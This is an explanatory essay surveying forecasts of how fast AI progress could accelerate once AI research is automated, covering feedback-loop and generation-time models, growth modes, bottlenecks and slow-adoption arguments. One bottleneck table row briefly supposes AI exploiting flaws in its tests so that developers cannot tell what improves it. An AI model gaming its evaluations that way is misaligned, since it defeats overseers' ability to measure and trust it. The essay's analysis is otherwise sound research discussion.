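Hardware need not stay fixed, however. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration alone. The estimates are about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. Chip production has the best odds, but that loop probably runs much more slowly than the software loop because it depends on building factories.

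*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that improve one another, along with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if no single sector does so alone. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if task automation advances fast enough.

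### Why generation time matters

All these equations allow faster-than-exponential growth. In the power-law form, any such growth reaches a singularity, but Ord shows that this result depends on the formula. If the rate of improvement is proportional to A × log(A), for example, growth is doubly exponential, which is faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes more productive in proportion to the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation for much the same reason, and doubted that a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

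Without further assumptions, growth like this would be a narrow special case. Ord argues that it becomes the normal case once a model includes the time each pass around the loop takes, which he calls the generation time. Continuous equations assume that every improvement helps with research immediately, but a new AI system has to be designed, trained and put to work before it can contribute to its successor.

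Suppose a system's capability, A, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year. If it grows continuously, it reaches infinity after one year. If improvements arrive only once a year, capability is 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. This growth is fast, but capability is finite at every date because a finite period contains a finite number of improvements, each of which adds a finite amount.

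The same is true if the generation time shrinks but never falls below some minimum, even a minimum of one second. Ord's theorem states that growth in discrete generations has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many passes fit into a finite period. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
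- Capability must rise without limit over those infinitely many passes.

Generation time must therefore approach zero fast enough for the total time to be finite. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total is infinite, but if it takes 1/n² years, the total is about 1.6 years. The size of each improvement matters much less. It is enough for every generation to add the same amount, or for the nth generation to add 1/n, because the sum of the improvements has no upper limit in either case.

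The classification is a poor guide to speed, as an extreme comparison by Ord shows. In one process, the nth pass takes 1/n years and multiplies capability A by 2^A. This process has no singularity. In another, the nth pass takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability, but it does have a singularity. If both start at a capability of 1, the process without a singularity reaches a number with 620 digits in just over two years. By then the other has roughly tripled its capability, and its singularity is about a century away.

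Eth and Davidson recognised that training time could slow an intelligence explosion, since training a leading model took months. But they argued that efficiency gains can also shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could make the next training run three times shorter and still leave a tenfold gain for making the system more powerful. If each run were somewhat shorter than the last, they suggested, training times could eventually approach zero.

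A singularity requires more than training times that keep getting shorter, because they could fall from 2 months to 1.5 months, 1.33 months and so on forever without going below one month. Ord expects some minimum of this kind. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades, and developing a better pretraining method might take months. An AI system can redesign its own scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools, in seconds, but Ord expects these quick redesigns to soon stop producing improvements if the underlying model does not change.

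### Solomonoff's example with and without a floor

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published a model of shrinking generation times in 1985. Computing speed had been doubling about every two years. In his model, AIs take over the work of improving computers. Each time computers double in speed, the AIs work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 0.5 years and so on. These times add up to 4 years, at which point the model's computing speed becomes infinite.

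The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the model can reach a singularity even if speed does not grow exponentially from one generation to the next. It is enough for the nth generation to be n² times as fast as the first. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, there is no singularity, but the generations still come in rapid succession. In that case, if the first generation lasts two years, there would be about 80 generations in the first ten years and more than 12,000 in the first twenty.

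Ord points out that Moore's law, the long-running trend in chip improvement, required more and more labour and capital, and that there are practical limits to how quickly manufacturers can produce a new generation of chips. Suppose that no doubling in Solomonoff's model can take less than three months. The first four doublings still take 3.75 years. The fifth takes another three months, so by year 4 computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. After that, speed doubles four times a year, a 16-fold annual increase.

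| Shortest possible doubling | Gain by year 4 | Gain by year 5 | Later growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (no feedback) | 4-fold | 4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 6 months | 16-fold | 64-fold | 4-fold |
| 3 months | 32-fold | 512-fold | 16-fold |
| 1 month | 64-fold | 262,144-fold | 4,096-fold |
| No minimum | Infinite | – | – |

If the minimum doubling time is one month rather than six, the gain is four times larger by year 4 and about 4,000 times larger by year 5. A forecaster would need to know this minimum but could not infer it from the early doublings.

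### The phases of an explosion

If generation time has a minimum and each pass improves capability by a constant percentage, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases.

At first, people do all the research and capability grows exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls, so growth becomes faster than exponential. During this phase, a model with a singularity might fit the data best.

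When the generation time gets close to its minimum, growth settles into a new exponential at machine speed. This continues until capability approaches some ceiling and growth slows. The curve of the whole transition has a steep middle section and two bends, and it never goes to infinity.

The phases depend on each pass bringing the same percentage gain. If each pass added only a fixed amount, growth would be linear once the generation time stopped falling. If the percentage gains kept rising, growth could remain faster than exponential. Capability could also reach its ceiling before the generation time reached its minimum, in which case there would be no long machine-speed phase.

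Observers would have trouble telling these cases apart. Capability could grow by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on indefinitely without reaching a singularity, though someone who saw the first three months might conclude that one was coming. This pattern would still multiply capability about 310-fold in its first year. Ord concludes that returns measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless an observer already knows the form of the equation. He suggests that leading AI companies could be required to report their generation times.

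### An abrupt step without a singularity

For people living through the transition, the practical concern is how much changes before they can respond, which can be a great deal even without a singularity. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times faster and then never accelerates it further. The growth curve would keep its shape, but each year would bring what used to be a decade of progress.

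Software can improve quickly even when progress is slowing. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7, the first doubling takes a month, and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Software still improves 32-fold in about 300 days.

The forecast by Davidson and Houlden also depends less on acceleration than its title might suggest. They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This gives 900 times as much labour, but their median estimate is that software progress becomes only eight times faster, because of duplicated effort and limited computing power. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so one year at this pace would bring the equivalent of four years of overall progress, even without further acceleration.

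They put the chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen in one year at about 60%, and the chance of at least ten years at about 20%. These figures assume that full automation has already happened, that computing power stays constant, and that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe. This is slower than Bostrom's days or weeks, but three years of progress at recent rates means a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software.

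In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to accelerate research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. If so, people would face within months decisions that earlier generations could have spread over decades. Faster AI progress would not automatically bring a posthuman condition, however, since new capabilities would still have to reach people's lives.

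How abrupt the step seems depends on how quickly institutions can act. Suppose a government took two years to pass a law about the fastest available computers. In Solomonoff's model with a minimum doubling time of three months, the fastest computers would be 256 times as fast by the time the law took effect.

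## The case for a series of changes instead of one step

The argument for an abrupt step relies on one feedback loop. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues treat that loop as only one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. They doubt that the arrival of AGI would be "a single transformative step change" and suggest that a series of large changes may be more likely, as AI brings breakthroughs in many areas of science and technology.

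They expect a series of changes, but not because they think progress will be slow. If AI keeps improving after it reaches human level, AGI is only one change among many, and later ones may be larger. Improvement may also accelerate, so the whole series could be short. Their definition of ASI requires it to be clearly more capable than AGI, but AI could gain that extra ability gradually.

It might also be hard to tell when ASI had arrived. People who gave an ASI only everyday tasks would not discover that it was superintelligent, and nobody could routinely compare an AI with thousands of experts working for ten years.

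### Four routes that feed one another

The first route is scaling, which means more computing power, larger models and more data. It is the only route with enough history to extrapolate from. Scaling could lead to ASI even if individual systems stopped becoming more intelligent. Suppose there is enough computing power to run 1,000 AGIs at first, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. Five years later there would be enough for 100 million, or for a million that run 100 times as fast. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that this would fall short of ASI. But 100 million AGIs of median human ability would be less capable than 100 million experts, and would help most with problems that divide easily into parts.

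New algorithms offer another route. Developers now train large models mainly on human-made data, fine-tune them, and then leave their parameters fixed. Genewein and colleagues expect that even AGI will need some additions, such as the ability to keep learning after training. A paradigm shift would go further, for example by replacing today's chips with hardware that works more like neurons. Such a shift might greatly reduce the need for data or energy, but nobody can forecast when it will happen.

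Superintelligence could also emerge from a collective of AGIs, such as a fully automated corporation or a market of AI agents. Large human organisations need layers of managers because people communicate slowly, whereas an AI chief executive could more or less talk to every employee. But human groups benefit from their members' different skills, and it is unclear how far near-identical AI systems could match this.

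The last route is recursive self-improvement, which Genewein and colleagues divide into three kinds by analogy with human evolution:

- "Genetic" improvement changes the AI's code or hardware. This is closest to Good's idea of a machine that designs a better machine.
- "Memetic" improvement works through data that saves later effort, such as software tools, proofs and training examples. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess by learning from its own games while its design stayed the same.
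- "Cooperative" improvement comes from specialisation. Dividing the work saves resources, which the group can use to grow and specialise further.

Memetic improvement can happen in very small steps, because other AI systems can use a new tool without waiting for the next model. Weak forms of self-improvement are arguably already happening, so this route may have no clear starting date. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) uses the same four routes but defines self-improvement more narrowly, as models modifying their own training process, data or architecture.

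The routes reinforce one another, so gains on different routes can multiply. For example, more efficient algorithms allow the same hardware to run more agents, whose work also provides training data. This compounding makes a failure on one route less likely to stop progress, but it also makes progress less likely to stay smooth, because an intelligence explosion depends on the same kind of compounding.

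### How digital minds benefit from more computing power

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence that grow with computing power:

- Input and output: current language models can take in several books in seconds.
- Thinking speed: faster hardware shortens each line of reasoning, and more hardware allows an AI to explore more of them at once.
- Memory: an AI can memorise large parts of the internet and keep far more in mind at once than a person can.
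- Change of hardware: an AI can move to a faster or more energy-efficient computer, possibly while it is running.
- Copying: a copy includes everything the original has learned, and operators can pause it or restore it from a backup.
- Shared experience: AI systems can replay one another's records, and identical systems can even pool the numerical updates through which they learn.

People also benefit from faster computers, but they still read and think at the same speed, so each increase in computing power widens the gap between people and AI systems. Human level is not a special point in this process. AI systems already surpass people in memory and reading speed but remain worse at some other tasks.

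Copying is the advantage most likely to cause a sudden change. It takes decades to raise and train a human specialist, but once one AI can do the job, the number of AI specialists depends only on the available hardware. However, the computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep abstractions partly because they can communicate so little information per second. A machine without this constraint might not develop the same ability.

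### Effective compute over a decade

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying three annual factors:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the last decade. Algorithms have improved by a factor of 3 a year, measured by how much less computing power they need to reach a given level of performance. One benchmark for this is AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012.

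They round the product down to 10, which gives a ten-billion-fold increase in a decade. The unrounded figure would give a 32-billion-fold increase, because small differences in the annual rate compound over ten years.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All three trends continue | 11.25-fold | 32 billion-fold |
| The same, rounded down | 10-fold | 10 billion-fold |
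| Investment stays constant | 4.5-fold | 3.4 million-fold |
| Investment and computing power per dollar stay constant | 3-fold | 59,000-fold |
| Investment stays constant and algorithms improve 6-fold a year | 9-fold | 3.5 billion-fold |

The investment trend is the least likely to last. Spending that grows 2.5-fold a year grows about 9,500-fold in a decade, so an annual budget of $10 billion would reach $95 trillion, not far below the yearly output of the world economy. If investment stopped growing immediately and the other two trends continued, a ten-billion-fold increase would take about 15 years instead of ten. But those trends might weaken too, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

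The 3-fold figure for algorithms is the most uncertain. Genewein and colleagues describe it as about twice the rate of Moore's law, but compounding twice as fast as 1.5-fold a year gives 2.25-fold a year. They also cite a more recent estimate of 6-fold. Comparisons with AlexNet measure efficiency, not new capabilities.

Nobody knows how much more capable AI becomes when effective compute grows tenfold. If each tenfold increase adds the same amount of capability, a ten-billion-fold increase over a decade would bring ten equal gains, one a year. If capability instead grows in proportion to effective compute, almost all of the decade's gain would come in the last year or two.

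### Seven bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues describe seven things that could slow or stop progress, and ways in which each might matter less than it seems.

| Bottleneck | How it could slow progress | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers may run out of high-quality human text later this decade | AI can produce new data in simulations and by interacting with people or other agents |
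| Cost and resources | Money, energy, chips or the connections between chips may not keep up | AI may earn enough to pay for further growth, and better algorithms need fewer resources |
| Limits of the present method | Large pretrained models may never overcome faults such as inventing facts | Developers keep adding new components, and these faults have become less severe |
| Harder research | Moore's law now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s | If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the number of AI researchers can grow 18-fold in about 15 months |
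| The abstraction barrier | AI trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones | Large groups of AGIs might still reach ASI, or AI might learn concepts from raw sensor data |
| Evaluation | AI may outgrow the available tests or exploit their flaws, so that developers can't tell what improves it | AI could create new tests, and developers could use open-ended goals such as scientific discovery |
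| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition may lead governments to restrict development | Economic and military competition rewards countries that continue |

Most of the offsetting factors are possibilities, and some solve only part of the problem. More AI researchers can do more thinking, for example, but they still have to wait for experiments.

The abstraction barrier, proposed by the report's co-author Alexander Lerchner, is the most contested item. As an illustration, he and his colleagues argue that a modern model trained only on scientific texts from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. AI has since produced important new mathematics. Their revised report cites an October 2026 paper by Anthropic's model Claude, which gives an algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT that takes less than exponential time. This is evidence against a strict version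 of the barrier, but mathematics does not require an AI to form concepts from physical observations.

Genewein and colleagues argue that AI would stall at exactly human level only if several of these bottlenecks were insurmountable. With low confidence, they think AI is more likely either to level off before it reaches AGI or to pass fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of ASI. This forecast assumes that self-improvement won't greatly accelerate progress, but they can't rule out that it will.

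The bottlenecks also support a series of changes because they slow some fields more than others. Computers can check a mathematical proof quickly, but a drug trial has to wait for human bodies to respond. Even if AI surpassed experts in both fields on the same day, new mathematics could arrive years before new medicines.

### Growth modes in economic history

The economist Robin Hanson described a different series of changes, based on the history of the world economy. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) models world output over two million years as three successive modes of exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Output doubles at regular intervals within each mode, and each mode is more than 100 times faster than the one before.

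To join two modes, x and y, he used this formula:

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The exponent a determines how sharply one mode replaces the other. When a is very large, the total follows whichever mode is larger, so the switch is instant. When a is close to 0, the two modes work together and the change is slow. Hanson's best-fit values were 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for the change to industry.

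| Mode | Doubling time | Time taken by the change to this mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | A few millennia |
| Industry | 6.3 years | A few centuries |
| Next mode, if the pattern continues | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | About five years |

Hanson estimated the lengths of the changes in a later IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*. He expected the economy to be doubling annually about three years after growth first became noticeably unusual, and thought it might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

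Whether these changes count as discrete depends on the timescale. The change to farming looks sharp on a graph that covers two million years, but it took more than 100 generations. Bostrom notes that for most of history, technology developed too slowly for people to notice. The change to industry also took longer than a lifetime. Hanson still describes discrete steps, but he expects several of them. The next would take five years, so it would be the first that one person could watch from beginning to end.

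In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson points out that factories can double physical capital in weeks or months, while the number of workers grows slowly. If factories could also make substitutes for almost all workers, the whole economy might double every month or so. This would take only human-level AI, so he expects it to happen before any intelligence explosion. This new growth mode might last only a year or so before something else changed.

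The evidence for this pattern is thin. There are only two changes between growth modes, or three counting the much earlier growth of animal brains, and the oldest output figures are reconstructed from population estimates. The dates are less reliable than the growth rates. One method puts the start of the next mode in 1976 or 1996, while others put it between 2067 and 2120. Hanson's preferred model, fitted only to data from before 1900, predicted 22-fold growth in the twentieth century, but actual growth was 37-fold. In another version of the paper's abstract, Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a faster mode within a century.

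The same history can also look like a single continuous acceleration, in which the Industrial Revolution continued a longer trend instead of beginning a new mode. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. But the next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that was taking even longer. A hyperbolic curve also fitted Hanson's data much less well, with an average error of 10% compared with 1.7%, and it reached infinity in 2004.

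Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of steady acceleration. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he argued that each technology eventually reaches its limits but another then takes over, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, so overall progress keeps accelerating. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade. At that pace, a century would bring almost 15,000 years of progress at the initial rate, half of it in the final decade.

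Kurzweil's curve of accelerating progress has no natural dividing point, because the same pattern would hold for any century, whenever it began. He nevertheless dated the singularity to 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created in a single year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. That date marks only a level on the curve, and Kurzweil denies that there is a discrete step. He also expected people to merge gradually with their technology, which would make the transition even less distinct.

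World output gives his view little support. Hanson notes that it grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003 despite enormous changes in technology. Progress in computing could have accelerated without much effect on the economy, but a transformation of human life would presumably affect output.

### Superintelligence as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler objected to the usual picture of a superintelligent AI as one rational agent with its own goals. In his alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, many AI systems each perform certain tasks, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, and together they eventually cover everything people can do.

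One of those tasks is developing new services. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides from the same year, argues that AI systems come from research and development, which consists of tasks that AI can automate. The result is "recursive technology improvement", and eventually a service for almost any purpose. A system that can produce a new service whenever someone needs one has general intelligence, even if none of its parts does.

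Agents can exist in this model, but as products. In his EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said they are useful for providing some services but not central. He also called this model the short path to superintelligence, so he did not propose it as a reason to expect slow progress. The abstract of *Reframing superintelligence* describes the automation of human tasks as "incremental yet potentially thorough". AI's overall level depends on how many tasks it can do and how well, so no particular service has to mark the moment when it becomes superintelligent.

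Drexler's model does not involve a single superintelligent machine, but it leaves open how quickly superintelligence could arrive. In a summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Shah (2019) explains that automated research could still cause an intelligence explosion, even before anyone builds a single general agent.

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, gives reasons to doubt many of his conclusions. One is that someone who wants to make money may prefer a single agent that can pursue this goal with little supervision to a collection of services that somebody has to combine. AI development since then has only partly fitted Drexler's account. Developers train one general model for many purposes, then add tools and software that let it act as an agent.

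### How supporters of an abrupt step reply

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts that Hanson has found a trend but asks what justifies extending it to AI. It compares this to predicting what would happen if someone dropped a 100-megaton nuclear bomb on New York City. Presumably one would start from what such a bomb does rather than from the city's past growth. Supporters of an abrupt step likewise start from what a self-improving AI would do. This is a fair objection to using the trend alone, but physicists understand nuclear bombs well, and nobody has seen a full intelligence explosion.

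The dispute affects how much time people would have to notice problems with AI systems. Hanson wrote that the next transition would last roughly a decade, and that this would be plenty of time to find them through ordinary testing. An explosion that took months would leave much less time, and so would the five years he gives in some of his other writing.

Supporters of an abrupt step can accept much of the gradual picture. The explosion Ord describes also begins with ordinary exponential growth, so years of smooth progress are compatible with both views. The existence of four routes would add little to the case for gradual change if self-improvement became far faster than the other three, because it would then largely determine how long the transition took.

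Genewein and colleagues agree that self-improvement could make the transition from AGI to ASI quite rapid. They differ from those who expect a single step mainly in how likely they think this is, and they admit that nobody understands the process well.

People also disagree about how far progress in AI research would carry over to other work. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) questions the common inference that general superintelligence would arrive soon after AI research is automated. He points out that AI companies have increasingly concentrated on coding and AI research. If skill at these tasks carries over to nearly everything else, AI could surpass experts in most fields within a short period. But if each field needs its own data and experiments, automated AI research would be one large change, and others would follow at different times.

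## The case that progress slows and adoption takes decades

Sceptics of a fast transition make two arguments, either of which could be right without the other. Some doubt that AI will keep improving at an accelerating rate. Others expect AI to improve a great deal but think people and organisations will take decades to put it to use.

### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that AI may come close to human level. He disputes advocates' claim that machine intelligence will then keep growing until it exceeds human intelligence by several orders of magnitude.

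Even exponential growth can be too slow to produce vastly superhuman intelligence quickly. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad considers claims of such rapid growth implausible at the outset, so he thinks their defenders need strong evidence and that a past trend is not enough.

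World population shows why accelerating growth may not continue. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to it that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Thorstad cites projections that population will instead level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

His next reason is that good ideas get harder to find. US regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields slowed. Thorstad's main example is Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), found that keeping it going took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.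 Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the problem, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them.

The slowest part of a process also limits how much the whole can speed up. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's processes can run faster and the rest cannot, the whole algorithm can get at most ten times faster. Hardware faces physical and financial limits too. When Thorstad wrote, the transistors in the best chips were only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory cost billions of dollars.

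Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of five tasks: chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

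These points also count against the two philosophical arguments that Thorstad examines. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. The comparison also confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent but could not have designed a computer.

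Bostrom appealed to Moore's law, arguing that if roughly constant effort doubles a system's capability every 18 months, further improvement must be getting easier as capability rises. But the effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold.

### How defenders of fast growth reply

The 18-fold figure is weaker evidence for a slowdown than it seems. At one doubling every two years, chips went through about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. If AI did the research, and each doubling of hardware doubled the number of AI researchers, the workforce would grow much faster than the difficulty of the work. In Eth and Davidson's terms, the returns parameter r would be about 5, far above the threshold of 1.

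This calculation treats labour as the only input, as the simplest models of software research do. Chip research also requires factories, equipment and experiments, which would not double along with the AI workforce.

It is also unclear whether a copy of an AI is worth as much as another researcher. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that hiring two people brings in two sets of ideas, whereas two copies of an AI are identical. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who wrote *rebooting the singularity* (2025) with Tom Davidson, responded by asking what would happen if a company could duplicate Ava, one of its best engineers. He argued that the copies would start with the same training but could learn new things, while a company that keeps hiring people has to accept weaker candidates. The critic granted this for a few copies but expected diminishing returns after that,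 because a firm staffed entirely by Avas would have all of Ava's blind spots.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also separate a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Thorstad's paper therefore offers only limited reassurance, because it argues against very large and sustained growth. A burst that compressed several years of AI progress into one and then faded would be consistent with most of what he says.

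Thorstad's evidence on performance also depends on the choice of scale. On the Elo scale used in chess, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad invited his opponents to supply measures that grow exponentially, and the evaluation group METR has since published one, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. He could reply that neither measure shows a proportionate increase in the ability to design AI.

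The two sides disagree less about sustained growth than their papers' titles suggest. Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. They expect frictions to bend the curve into an S shape long before it reaches infinity, but say nobody knows where the bend will come. Ord's analysis of generation times points the same way. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI is helping to improve AI and expects at least a year of rapid progress, but doubts that this will lead to a fast takeoff. Thorstad's general reasons for a slowdown do not show that it will come before superintelligence, because an S-curve that levels off just above human ability looks the same at the beginning as one that levels off a millionfold higher.

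### The gap between a capability and its use

The other argument for a slow transition would apply even if AI improved quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being a separate species or a potential superintelligence. They use "normal" to describe how a technology spreads, not to suggest that its effects are small.

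*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes three processes. Invention produces new methods and capabilities, innovation turns them into products, and diffusion spreads the products through society. In an example from a reviewer for the law journal Jotwell, creating a new language model is invention, using it to build a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. In slides with the same title, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation, when people change what they do because the technology exists.

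A company can release a model to millions of people in a day, but a hospital may need a tested product, new procedures, trained staff and a regulator's approval before it can rely on that model. If these steps have to happen in order, the slowest largely determines when patients notice a difference. A better model shortens only some of them.

Electricity took about four decades to raise factory productivity, as the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). At first, factory owners replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. Larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold over decades for similar reasons.

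A disappointing or impressive model is therefore not evidence for or against Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned that readers who had moved towards it because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor say after 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor had not predicted that AI capabilities would stall, a view that progress in 2026 has severely tested. In May 2026, they repeated in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that many "speed limits" lie between a new capability and its economic impact. In July, in his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Narayanan said that their framework is correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement.

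In September Narayanan responded to a chart from Anthropic on how much of its AI research its models perform. He listed six steps that he thinks people wrongly treat as one: delegating a task, automating the task, automating the whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement, and an intelligence explosion. His precedent was programming, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers. These teams release software moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are much better off.

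Narayanan predicts that even automating every task in most intellectual jobs would not cause a discontinuity. He argues that AI can take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving people the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks. He also worries that AI could make individual researchers more productive without speeding up science, because researchers who use similar models may end up with similar ideas. This worry resembles the objection about a company full of Avas.

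By November the emphasis had changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation to study the bottlenecks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, call advanced AI transformative, and say they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to measure progress towards it. But they still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society.

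Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years. Unlike many sceptics, they also ask whether trials could become faster, perhaps by running some tests in computer simulations. This slightly weakens the forecast of slow change, since a delay that people can shorten may not last for decades. Regulators could approve a new kind of trial in much less time than it took to rebuild the world's factories.

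Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agrees that AI has so far looked like an ordinary general-purpose technology in the labour market, but he doubts that its risks are ordinary.

Slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out. An attacker does not have to reorganise a company before using AI to cause harm. Kapoor and Narayanan instead base their case about misuse on the balance between attackers and defenders, and on how well society can prepare.

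### How a few tasks can hold back an economy

Economists often model production as a set of tasks, some of which machines can do. Suppose that a job consists of steps that have to be done one after another, that AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of x, and that the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then becomes faster by this factor:

1 / (s/x + 1 − s)

If AI does 90% of a job 100 times faster, the whole job gets only about nine times faster, because the remaining 10% now takes up 92% of the time. Even if AI did its share a million times faster, the whole job would get only about ten times faster.

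| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 100 times | No limit |

An economy works in a similar way if its products are poor substitutes for one another. Free legal advice does not replace a house or a hip operation. If they are good substitutes, people can switch to whatever has become cheap, and the limit disappears. One common formula covers both cases:

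Y = (s·x^ρ + 1 − s)^(1/ρ)

Y is total output relative to its starting level, and ρ (rho) measures how easily one kind of output replaces another. With ρ at −1, this formula is the same as the one above. With ρ at 0.5, s at 0.9 and x at 100, output rises 83-fold instead of nine-fold, and output has no upper limit as x grows.

In a keynote described in *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that human bottlenecks will limit AI to raising economic growth from about 2% to about 2.5% a year. The economy would then double every 28 years instead of every 35. After 25 years it would be 13% larger than it would have been at 2%, a valuable gain but one that few people would call a singularity.

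The table also shows that the limit rises as AI automates more of the work. Raising the automated share from 90% to 99% increases the maximum gain from 10-fold to 100-fold, and automating the last 1% removes the limit. If AI took over half of the remaining human work every year, the maximum would double every year. This helps explain why Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Genewein and colleagues add that the tasks that still need people would become the most rewarding to automate.

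*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2023) examines whether AI could cause explosive growth, meaning growth roughly ten times as fast as today's. Like Hanson, Erdil and Besiroglu start from the fact that factories can make machines but not workers, a limit that disappears if AI can do the workers' jobs. If the economy then doubles its buildings, machines and AI workers, output doubles, which pays for another doubling. If the larger AI workforce has also found ways to make everything 10% more productive, output rises 2.2-fold, and the next expansion can be larger. As in the models of software research, this feedback can outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

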